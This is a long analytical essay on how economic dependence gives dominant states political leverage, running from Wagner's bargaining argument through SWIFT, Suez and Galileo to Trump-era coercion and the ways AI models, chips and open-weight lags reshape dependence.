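In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner used bargaining theory to argue that a state cannot get political concessions merely because its trading partner needs the trade more, since it may already have used that advantage to get a better price.

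Suppose trade between Germany and Bulgaria earns the two countries 70 million marks a year more than they could earn elsewhere. Bulgaria needs the trade more, so hard bargaining gives Germany 40 million and Bulgaria 30 million. Germany then demands that Bulgaria dismiss a minister, which the Bulgarian government would pay 10 million to avoid. Agreeing would leave Bulgaria with the equivalent of 20 million, which is still better than no trade. But Bulgaria can refuse, because a stoppage would also cost Germany its 40 million. If Germany could have made Bulgaria give up another 10 million, it would already have done so by paying less for Bulgarian tobacco.

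Germany can still buy the minister's dismissal. If it pays 15 million more for Bulgarian tobacco, Bulgaria comes out 5 million ahead after subtracting the 10 million that keeping him is worth to it. Germany gains too if it values his removal at more than 15 million. In Wagner's account, influence through trade requires a deal of this kind, which leaves both sides better off than a bargain about money alone. Whether such a deal is possible depends on how much each side values the concession, not on which side needs the trade more, so a weak state can sometimes buy a political favour from a strong one.

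The high prices Germany paid fit this argument well, since Germany was paying more than it had to and could ask for something in return. Wagner notes that some readers took this to be all Hirschman meant, although Hirschman denied that subsidies were necessary. Patience also matters, because a needy government that can wait may get better terms than a comfortable one in a hurry, and Germany was in a hurry to rearm.

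Hirschman's claim holds in a narrower form, because ordinary trade rarely uses up a state's bargaining power. Merchants agree most prices without considering what their governments could extract by threatening a ban. Wagner accepts that a large state loses its trade influence only if it sets tariffs to get the best possible terms, and few states do so consistently. An American developer may likewise charge a foreign hospital an ordinary subscription for a model the hospital would pay far more to keep. The US government did not set that price, and it can use the difference between what the hospital pays and what it would pay to demand something else. Wagner's argument implies that a dominant power that charges its dependents as much as it can will have less political influence over them.

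### The weaker side pays more attention

In "Beyond Asymmetry" (1978), Hirschman criticised his own book. He had treated unequal dependence as a lasting condition that could end only if national control of trade were limited, and had overlooked how the dependent country would respond. Ministers in a small country deal daily with the relationship with its main customer, while the large country has dozens of such relationships and often leaves this one to a junior official. The small country therefore works harder to loosen the tie than the large one works to keep it. Womack made a similar point about Vietnam, which watched China far more closely than China watched it.

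Serbia had already reduced its dependence on a dominant trading partner. At the start of 1906, more than four-fifths of its exports went to Austria-Hungary. That year Austria-Hungary closed its border to Serbian livestock in a dispute over a customs union between Serbia and Bulgaria and a Serbian order for guns. Serbia built slaughterhouses, shipped goods through the Ottoman port of Salonika and found buyers in Germany and elsewhere. Within two years, well under half of Serbia's exports went to Austria-Hungary.

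Bulgaria in the 1930s could be just as attentive and achieve less, because the buyers it needed were protecting their own farmers or buying from their colonies. Attention helps a dependent state find and use a way out of its dependence, but it may not be enough to create one.

### Dependence from within

Hirschman's tobacco merchants show how a foreign market can change politics inside a country. Latin American economists and sociologists made such changes their main subject from the late 1940s. They asked why countries that had exported coffee, copper and beef for a century were still poor, and looked for an explanation in the kind of economy that exporting had created.

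Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who led the United Nations commission for Latin America, divided the world in 1949 into an industrial centre and a periphery that sold it raw materials. He argued that unions and large firms in the centre kept much of the gain from more productive factories as wages and profits, while competition and surplus labour in the periphery passed the gain from more productive mines and farms to foreign buyers as lower prices. He cited British trade data in which a given quantity of raw materials bought about a third less manufactured goods in the late 1930s than in the late 1870s. Critics replied that part of the fall came from cheaper shipping, and that manufactured goods such as tractors had improved in quality. Prebisch proposed protecting new domestic industries so that they could replace imports.

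Andre Gunder Frank, a German-born economist, thought this far too mild. In *Capitalism and Underdevelopment in Latin America* (1967) he described a chain in which foreign centres drew wealth from Latin American capitals, which drew it from provincial towns, which drew it from villages. He thought these ties produced the poverty. He argued that Latin American industry had done best when wars and the Depression weakened the ties with the foreign centres, and that only a revolution could break them for good.

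The sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto disagreed with Frank about growth. *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969) argues that a dependent country can industrialise, sometimes fast, but that foreign firms and their local partners will shape what it makes and who benefits. They also thought domestic politics made a large difference. Where local landowners controlled the export trade, as in Argentina, the profits could support towns and industry at home. Where a foreign company owned the mine or plantation, the state depended on the taxes it could get from the company. Brazil in the 1960s had a newer kind of dependence, in which foreign carmakers produced for the Brazilian middle class and relied on technology from abroad.

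East Asian growth most weakened the case for Frank's version of dependency theory. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection, aid and export markets, so by his reasoning they should have stagnated. South Korea's income per head was about half of Brazil's in 1960 and well above it by 1990. The United States now depends on Taiwan for AI chips.

Neither country relied only on opening its economy. South Korea's government limited foreign ownership, directed bank loans to chosen firms and often made support conditional on export sales. The United States tolerated this protection largely because it needed both countries against communist neighbours. Most of this history fits Cardoso and Faletto's account, since they expected the outcome to depend on local coalitions and on the terms of the foreign tie. Their account is also harder to refute, because it allows for both growth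 and stagnation. It is most useful as a guide to what to look for inside a dependent state. For example, where a ministry rents AI models from abroad, the firms that resell them may lobby against a domestic service.

### Power from the middle of a network

In 2012 the United States could do Iran great harm through the banking system, even though the two countries hardly traded. Hirschman's table would show no American hold over Iran, because it had so little trade to measure. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains this hold by looking at the networks through which third parties trade.

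Iranian banks, like nearly all others, sent their international payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. European and American banks had founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a rival system owned by a New York bank, but in doing so they created a hub that governments could use. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the rest, and by 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions.

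Governments have used SWIFT both as a chokepoint and for surveillance. In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used legal orders to obtain SWIFT's payment records and searched them for terrorist finance. Farrell and Newman call this kind of surveillance the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could observe the inmates.

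To have both powers, a government needs laws and agencies that can make private firms obey, as well as the right location. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could spy on internet traffic because so much of it ran through American companies. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, called it "a home game for us". But the government had no comparable means of ordering those companies to shut other states out, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests better.

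*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Wagner's objection has little force against a hub like SWIFT, whose members pay small fees for a service they could hardly do without. Those fees use almost none of the hub's bargaining power, and a government can use the rest without having paid for it.

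Farrell and Newman also predict that coercion will drive states away. A state stays in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs, and each time a member is cut off, the others reassess those costs. After Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, Russia built its own messaging system. American allies matter most to this prediction because they control important hubs themselves or could credibly build new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the same reasoning to frontier models and expect coercion to encourage states to leave.

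Evidence since 2019 suggests that leaving an established system is slow. When SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks in March 2022, Russia's own system could carry domestic payments, but few foreign banks had joined it. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to support trade with Iran outside the American financial system. It completed one transaction before closing in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains why market share is a poor guide to a supplier's power over its buyers. That power depends heavily on the cost of switching, the stocks a buyer holds and the time needed to build new capacity. Even a buyer who finds another chip may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

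The dominant power can also make it harder for dependent states to end their dependence. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, argues that states that control hubs resist their dependents' attempts to diversify because they would lose leverage if those attempts succeeded. In May 2019, before INSTEX had made any payment, a US Treasury official warned its president that the company and anyone associated with it could lose access to the American financial system.

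## The United States and its allies after 1945: power limited by bargains

In 2019 the US Treasury threatened INSTEX, a company that three American allies had set up, in a warning to its president. Those allies had accepted American leadership for seventy years, and for most of that time the United States had pressed them less hard than it could have. In 1945 it made about half of the world's manufactured goods and was the only state with atomic bombs. It lent and gave Western Europe money to rebuild, and for years it let European governments restrict imports from the United States to save dollars. Meanwhile, it overthrew an elected government in Central America. An explanation of American restraint has to account for its conduct in both regions.

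### Who pays for an orderly world

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country took charge. He thought that in a slump some country has to keep its market open to imports, keep lending abroad and supply cash to banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States declined to do it even though it had the money.

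In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin took a less generous view of a leading state's motives. He argued that the state that wins a great war writes the rules to suit itself, and keeps order because it gains the most from it. Its costs then rise while its technology spreads to rivals, until it has to drop commitments or make its followers pay more. Political scientists call this family of arguments hegemonic stability theory. They use "hegemony" more loosely than Doyle does, to mean a large lead in wealth and arms.

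Hegemonic stability theory treats order as a public good, a benefit that is hard to withhold from anyone and that one state can use without leaving less for others. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory describes two kinds of leader, a benevolent one who pays for the good and a coercive one who makes others contribute. Suppose a naval patrol costs 60 million dollars a year and keeps a sea safe for trade, a benefit worth 80 million to the leader and 50 million to its allies combined.

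| Imaginary figures, $ million a year | Leader's net gain | Allies' net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pays the whole cost | 20 | 50 |
| Leader charges the allies 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Leader charges the allies 55 | 75 | −5 |

A coercive leader can thus leave its allies better off than they would be without it, as long as it doesn't charge too much. If it charged them 55 million, they would prefer no patrol. Snidal also doubted that smaller states are as helpless as the theory assumes. If several of them can run the patrol together, the leader's decline may even leave them better off.

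Robert Keohane accepted in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state makes it easier to set up international rules, but he argued that the rules can outlast its dominance. An organisation such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is much harder to create than to maintain. It keeps governments informed about what the others are doing and makes further agreements easier to reach. A government that cheats damages its reputation with others whose cooperation it will need later. When Keohane wrote, after a decade of talk about American decline, world trade had not collapsed as it had in the 1930s. This fits his argument but barely tests it, because the United States still had by far the largest economy.

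### A leader that ties its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry examines what states do with the power they gain by winning a major war. A victor can extract gains from weaker states at once, but then it must keep enforcing its will, and its gains shrink as its lead does. Or it can offer to limit how it uses its power if the others accept rules that favour it, and those rules may still benefit it after its lead has gone.

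Weaker states need a reason to believe a stronger state's offer of restraint because they fear both domination and abandonment, as Talbert (2019) puts it in a review of Ikenberry's *After Victory*. Ikenberry argues that binding institutions make either course slow, visible and damaging to the stronger state. NATO put American troops in Europe, where withdrawing them would cause a public quarrel, and gave allied officers a part in planning. Ikenberry thinks democracy also helps, because foreign governments can lobby Congress and read about a change of policy in the newspapers before it happens.

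In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that such institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. A simpler explanation for American restraint is that the United States needed strong allies against the Soviet Union. Ikenberry could reply that NATO survived the Soviet collapse and took in new members. Yet the institutions did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003 over French and German objections and without the approval of the UN Security Council. France and Germany stayed out of the war and suffered little for it, so they were largely free to decide how to use their own troops, though they could not restrain the United States.

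### Authority in exchange for order

David Lake describes the bargain as a kind of social contract in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). A dominant state supplies order, including protection from attack, and in return, subordinate states accept its right to give certain commands. He places colonies and modern alliances on one scale, according to how much sovereignty the weaker side has handed over. In a companion article, *Regional hierarchy* (Lake, 2009), he measures American authority between 1950 and 2000 with four indicators.

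| Indicator | How Lake measures it | Highest scores in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | American troops in the country, divided by its population | Panama |
| Alliances | 1 divided by the number of its allies that are not also American allies, counting the country itself as one | Most of the Americas and Western Europe |
| Currency | Four steps, from a floating exchange rate to using the dollar | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
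| Trade | Trade with the United States as a share of national income, minus the same shares for the other permanent members of the Security Council | Canada |

A country allied only with the United States and American allies scores 1 on the second indicator, and one with three other allies scores 1/4. Lake adds the first two indicators to form an index of security hierarchy and the last two to form an index of economic hierarchy.

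He reports that subordinate states spend less of their income on defence and trade more openly, especially with one another. He also reports that the United States is more likely to come to their aid in a crisis, and that they are more likely to join its wars, even if they do no more than declare war. The effect on defence spending holds for security hierarchy but not for economic hierarchy, as Williams notes in *Rules and Enforcement*, since using the dollar does not bring American troops to a country.

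Lake's figures measure dependence better than they measure consent. He treats a government's long failure to find other trading partners as a sign that it tacitly accepts the dominant state's influence. By that reasoning, Bulgaria accepted German authority in 1938, when it had almost no other buyers for its tobacco. Lake describes NATO's early years as a bargain, but even his account includes considerable pressure. American law made military aid conditional on bases and operating rights, and Washington threatened to rearm Germany unilaterally to get more from the other Europeans.

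### Britain builds its own bomb

British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the war, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a paper that promised full collaboration afterwards. Congress did not know about the paper. In August 1946 it passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which ended the promised collaboration by barring Americans from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any other country.

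Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone. Its first test, on 3 October 1952, had a yield of about 25 kilotons, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Britain hoped the test would reopen American laboratories to its scientists. A month later the United States tested a thermonuclear device some 400 times as powerful, and Britain did not get the access it wanted, according to UK Defence Journal. Britain then built a hydrogen bomb and tested it successfully in November 1957. In the summer of 1958 Congress changed the law to allow the sharing of weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress of its own. In July the two governments signed the Mutual Defense Agreement, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes as the end of years of separate, parallel programmes.

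The British engineer Leonard Owen said that the McMahon Act was "probably one of the best things that happened", because it had made the British think for themselves. He had a point, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also helped Britain, because the shock made Eisenhower keen to pool allied science. France tested a bomb in 1960 but got no agreement like Britain's. In the mid-1960s, when France was loosening its ties with NATO, Washington even held up the sale of large American computers to French weapons laboratories. Britain seems to have won American help because it had a bomb and Washington also trusted its government.

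The agreement replaced one dependence with another. From 1963 Britain bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines. NonproArchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) reproduces a 1987 memo in which British officials assessed how easily the United States could withdraw its help. They judged the missile contracts as secure as Britain could reasonably expect, but the exchange of information less so, because it depended on whether Washington thought Britain credible. Between 1963 and 1971, when Britain largely stopped testing, the Americans had withdrawn all but basic technical support. To keep receiving American help, Britain therefore had to maintain a capability of its own. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, reprinted from *The Economist*, cites the British case as a precedent for the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off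 from two AI models.

South Korea and Taiwan started nuclear weapons programmes later and had to stop. President Park Chung-hee began South Korea's after the United States withdrew a division of some 20,000 men from the country in 1971. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for South Korea's next nuclear power station, and then that it would put the whole security relationship in question. Park cancelled the purchase in January 1976, though some research continued for several years.

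Taiwan promised in the 1970s to stop its nuclear weapons work but continued it in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of its nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. The United States then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium. Taiwan relied on American arms, and its nuclear power stations ran on fuel that the United States controlled.

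Lake's exchange describes South Korea fairly well, since Seoul gave up a weapon and kept a garrison. It describes Taiwan less well, because the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan eight years before and still expected obedience. Washington had good reasons to fear a nuclear arms race in Asia, and by then South Korea and Taiwan had both signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But Britain's case also differed because it could finish its bomb without American supplies, while South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for loans, fuel and protection when their programmes were still years from a weapon.

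### Guatemala, 1954

On paper, the United States had also limited its power over Latin America. The Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), which it signed in 1948, forbids any state to intervene in another's affairs, directly or indirectly, for any reason.

Jacobo Árbenz won Guatemala's presidency in 1950 and two years later began giving idle farmland to peasants. He took some 400,000 acres from United Fruit, an American banana company, and offered to pay the value the company had declared for tax. In 1953 Eisenhower approved a CIA plan to remove him. A few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras in June 1954, while CIA pilots bombed towns and a CIA radio station falsely reported that a large army was on the march. Guatemala's officers would not fight because they feared that American marines would come next. Árbenz resigned on 27 June.

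International institutions did not protect him. Three months earlier, the United States had persuaded an OAS conference to declare that communist control of any American state would endanger them all. When Guatemala appealed to the UN Security Council, Washington warned Britain and France that if they supported a hearing, it would feel free to take an independent position on their troubles in Egypt and North Africa. Both abstained, and the Council voted five to four against considering the appeal.

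Historians disagree about how much United Fruit mattered in the US-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer stressed the company's influence in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), while Piero Gleijeses argued in *Shattered Hope* (1991) that fear of communism would have been enough to make the United States act. The Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopoly within days of the coup, which suggests that the company did not control the US government.

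Lake's later work explains the contrast with Europe better than his contract does. In *Indirect Rule*, Lake (2024) describes how a dominant state supports a friendly faction inside a weaker state, and the faction then adopts the policies the dominant state wants. He expects this where the dominant state has large interests that it cannot move elsewhere and where keeping the faction in power takes few resources. Fordham's review of the book adds that such rule breeds hostility because it leaves the other faction worse off. In Western Europe, the parties that wanted an American alliance could usually win elections. The CIA still secretly funded the Christian Democrats and their partners in Italy's 1948 election, so Europe differed partly in how much help friendly parties needed. In Guatemala, the friendly faction could not win a vote, and the United States replaced the government.

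Lake finds that regions under strong American authority, such as North America (in which he includes Central America), are the most peaceful. But he counts only conflict between states, so his figures leave out coups and civil wars, including the one that began in Guatemala in 1960 and killed around 200,000 people.

### Suez, 1956

Two years after that warning about Egypt, Washington opposed British and French policy there. Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956, and Israel, Britain and France attacked at the end of October. Eisenhower had opposed the use of force, and the United States got the UN General Assembly to pass a resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

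Britain's weak point was its currency. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank of England held the pound at $2.80 by buying pounds with its dollar reserves. The Bank believed that if the reserves fell below $2 billion, the markets would expect a devaluation. After the attack, investors sold pounds heavily and the reserves shrank. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, had counted on American help or, failing that, an IMF loan. The IMF was supposed to be above politics, but a large loan still depended on American support.

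During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States needed only to withhold financial help to get British troops out of Egypt. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, but the US Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, wanted the troops withdrawn and said Britain would have support when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". The British government announced on 3 December that it would withdraw, a day before Macmillan, the chancellor, had to publish November's reserve losses. Humphrey had been warning that a large loan might cause a run on the IMF, but he now proposed one of $1.3 billion. Britain would draw $561 million at once and hold $739 million in reserve. The IMF's rules forbade lending against a large and sustained flight of capital, yet its board approved the loan within days, with only Egypt abstaining.

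American conduct over Suez looks restrained in one respect, because Washington made a single demand and, once Britain met it, restored Britain's credit in full and asked for no say in how Britain governed itself. Humphrey could also point to a charter that Britain had signed, so the pressure was not just one official's whim. But in Pettit's terms the United States still dominated Britain, because the charter did not bind both sides. The United States had kept Guatemala's appeal off the Security Council's agenda two years earlier, and Britain could not put the same pressure on the dollar that Humphrey had put on the pound.

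Britain and France drew opposite lessons. Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, decided that Britain should never again be so at odds with Washington, and the nuclear agreement followed the next year. France put more effort into its own bomb and into the European Economic Community.

### A free signal that Europe paid to replace

The American navigation system GPS is closer to a public good than most of what the United States has supplied. An additional user does not reduce the service for others, and nobody pays a fee. However, the US Air Force added an error to the civilian signal that could put a receiver off by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the error, but American troops were short of them in the Gulf War of 1991 and were using civilian ones, so the Air Force had to switch the error off. Later the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that largely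 cancelled the error near the coast.

On 1 May 2000, President Clinton ended the practice of adding deliberate error to civilian GPS signals, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. The military no longer needed the error because it had learned to block the signal in a chosen region.

By then the European Commission had already proposed a European system, Galileo. It had looked into sharing GPS, but the United States would not share control of a military system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to allied defence ministers to object to the plan. Jacques Chirac, the French president, warned that without Galileo Europeans would become vassals. EU governments approved it in March 2002. The Americans mainly worried that Galileo's secure signal would overlap with their own new military signal, so that they could not jam Galileo's without harming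 their own. In 2004 the EU agreed to move its signal, and the United States stopped opposing the project. Galileo began service in 2016.

Ikenberry's theory explains Europe's decision to build Galileo better than hegemonic stability theory or Lake's theory does. Allies had a say in NATO's decisions, but none sat on the board that decided when to degrade or deny the GPS signal. Hegemonic stability theory predicts that Europe would have used the free signal and saved its money, and Lake's predicts that it would have trusted its protector. Galileo's secure signal has since created the same problem for others. When Britain left the EU, its armed forces lost guaranteed access to that signal, although British firms had helped build the system.

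### The bargain in 2025 and 2026

In Donald Trump's second term, the United States began to use advantages over its allies that earlier presidents had mostly not used. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) argues that the country now tries to come out ahead in every dealing, with allies as much as with rivals. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and agreed to drop tariffs on American industrial goods. According to Walt, EU leaders hoped this would keep Trump supporting Ukraine. Japan and South Korea promised large investments in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Trump imposed a 40% tariff on Brazil because it was prosecuting a former president he liked, but Brazil refused to give way. He lifted part of the tariff in November, after it had helped raise American food prices.

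Greenland was a more serious case because the United States was demanding territory from Denmark, a NATO ally. Danish military intelligence wrote in December 2025 that the United States no longer ruled out military force even against allies. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with new tariffs for opposing an American takeover of Greenland, but withdrew the threat a few days later. In February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them, and the administration turned to other laws.

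Walt expects the strategy to fail. If the United States never carries out a threat to stop protecting an ally, the threat loses force, and if the United States does carry it out, it has nothing left to threaten with. Wagner's argument about trade supports the same conclusion. Walt cites Nazi Germany's trade with its neighbours as an earlier example, but Athens is a better one, because Ritschl found little exploitation in the German trade before the armies arrived.

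The allies have slowly begun to look for ways to depend less on the United States. Canada aims to double its exports to other countries within ten years. It has also announced a partnership with China that lets in Chinese electric cars. The New Republic's *Donald Trump Has Lit a Global Match* presents this as a break with decades of following Washington. The EU has signed trade agreements with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur, but none of these measures replaces American troops.

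In a February 2026 interview (Maben, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*), Ikenberry said the order was more likely to collapse than he had thought in 2018. He still expected NATO to survive, because a president needs Congress to leave it, but he accepted that a president could hollow it out. Allies now know that voters can return such a president to office, so he thinks Congress would have to take back control of tariffs and security policy before they could trust American promises again. This is a large concession, because *After Victory* treated American democracy as a reason to believe those promises.

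His defenders think the order is worth repairing. Foreign Affairs' *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) argues that for eight decades the United States saw a national interest in making other countries secure and prosperous, which gave them an interest in its leadership. The Stimson Center's *A Free World That Works* argues instead that this order achieved its original purpose and has outlived it. From the left, Watkins, in *Trump Abroad*, describes American aims since 1945 as defending capitalism worldwide and advancing American interests within it. On her reading, the United States had less restraint to lose. Guatemala's case supports her view, but she would find it harder to explain why Washington took so much less in Europe than it could have. Skidelsky, in *What comes after America's retreat?* (2026), sees a move from world hegemony to a regional empire in the Americas, which would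 bring the rest of the hemisphere closer to Guatemala's position than to Britain's.

Lake's theory predicts that if the dominant state stops supplying protection, the others will stop accepting its commands. Musgrave, in *Dual Collapse*, thinks that American legitimacy among allies has already fallen further than most Americans realise. South Korea, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme under American pressure, will be a hard test. In 2026 Trump cut back the yearly military exercises with South Korea, citing his good relations with North Korea's ruler, Kim Jong-un. The Irish Times' *The wheels are coming off the US world order* (2026) warns that cutting South Korea off could cause a war, which the exercises never did. In recent polls, about seven in ten South Koreans have said that their country should build its own bomb.

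## How AI capability differs from land, oil and trade

Loans, reactor fuel and troops gave the United States its hold over South Korea. American officials now describe AI as an equally important resource. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel and that the twenty-first "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes him at the start of a comparison between today's AI business and last century's oil concessions. An AI model has several properties that no oilfield has, some of which make it easier for a dominant power to show restraint and others easier for it to dominate.

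### Many users, one model

When Athens gave land on a conquered island to its own settlers, the islanders lost it. An AI model, however, can serve a Kenyan bank and a Chilean ministry at the same time without either having less of it. This favours restraint, because a dominant power can use AI without taking it away from its dependents, and its developers earn money by sharing it.

Chips weaken the effect, because a chip serving a Kenyan bank cannot serve anyone else at the same time. When chips are short, serving foreigners leaves less capacity for users at home. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, writes that geopolitics as well as commerce shaped which countries got Nvidia's newest chips first in late 2025. Some AI capabilities are also less valuable when others have them. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is worth more to an army whose enemy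 has nothing as good.

Many users can share a closed AI model at once, but its owner can cut off any one of them, which the provider of Snidal's naval patrol cannot do. GPS can also serve any number of users, yet Europe paid to build its own system.

### Copying, and the encryption controls of the 1990s

A model's weights, unlike an oilfield, can be copied by anyone who gets hold of them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in about three and a half hours.

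The US government has tried before to keep a copyable technology from foreigners. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, American firms then either sold foreigners deliberately weakened products or left foreign markets. Netscape, the leading browser company, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

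Strong encryption spread abroad despite American export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1997 his company printed the source code of a new version in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In January 2000 the government let firms export most strong encryption products. The Atlantic Council attributes this change to open-source software, collective pressure from Europe and commercial demand. American court rulings that treated source code as speech probably helped too. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies, into using the weak keys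 designed for export under the old rules.

Encryption was about as hard to contain as any technology. Its mathematics had been in print since the 1970s, and the program fitted on a floppy disk and ran on any home computer. A closed AI model is much easier to contain because its users never have the model file. Anyone who stole the file would also need the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, for example, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists a configuration with 64 or more chips.

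A rival can still copy some of a closed model's behaviour through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. In late July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 came out, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were doing this illicitly, according to a Japanese trade report, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. But distillation requires access to the closed model, so its developer can look for suspicious accounts and shut them, whereas Zimmermann's readers did not need anyone's permission.

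The ease of copying an AI model helps dependent states mainly when the developer chooses to release the weights. Otherwise it hurts these states, because fear of theft gives the developer and its government a reason to keep the weights in their own country and rent out access.

### Cutting off access without troops

A government can withdraw a closed AI model from a dependent state by sending an order to the company that runs it, provided the company obeys. Athens, by contrast, needed a long siege to subdue Thasos, and the Ming needed an army to take Vietnam. This ease of withdrawal favours domination more than any other property of AI, because a power that can coerce with so little effort has less reason to reserve coercion for serious disputes. The power can also cut off a single ministry and leave the rest of the country connected.

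India's purchase of French Rafale fighters, which Gupta describes, created a milder kind of dependence. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French approval to add its own weapons, but France can't immediately ground the jets India already has.

Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a model's answers, makes them less accurate or quietly substitutes an older version. The customer might not notice, and the supplier could deny it. A customer can partly protect itself by giving the model the same test questions every week. Suppose it uses 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. Chance will move the result by a percentage point or two, so the customer could detect a fall to 75% but not one to 79%. But a supplier that recognised the test questions could answer them normally and degrade everything else.

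Remote control does have one advantage for the dependent state, which is that the dominant power doesn't need garrisons or governors and so may leave domestic politics alone, as Washington did with Britain in 1956. Yet a foreign model has some influence on domestic life even when no government orders it. Yew and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. This answer contradicted the South Korean government's position and encouraged Korean efforts to build models at home.

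### A lead that has to be renewed

Unlike conquered land, a lead in AI shrinks unless its holder keeps building better models, because others learn the same methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips cannot be a permanent chokepoint because smugglers get around controls and engineers find ways to get more from less hardware. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that was short of chips but released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors.

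The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, gives a measure of the remaining lead. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. DeepSeek and others have therefore kept pace with the best closed models, but these estimates don't show the gap narrowing.

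Scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow the same calculation for individual models. The last column shows how much earlier a closed model first scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model, date in 2026 | Score | Best closed score that day | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January | 148.2 | 155.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
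| GLM-5.2, 16 June | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, which could change any of these lags by a month or more. The gap also changes abruptly. If a ministry had lost access to the best closed model in late June and switched to GLM-5.2, its new model would have scored 10.5 points lower. A month later, it could have switched to Kimi K3 instead, and the drop would have been about half as large.

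A planner who converts a lag in months into points by multiplying it by the trend will underestimate the first loss, because new models arrive in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes 4.7 points in four months, but the measured gap is 8. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, and the count for its lag starts on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level with 153.1. So 2.1 points of the later gap already existed on the first day. The other 5.5 points opened over the next five months, close to the trend.

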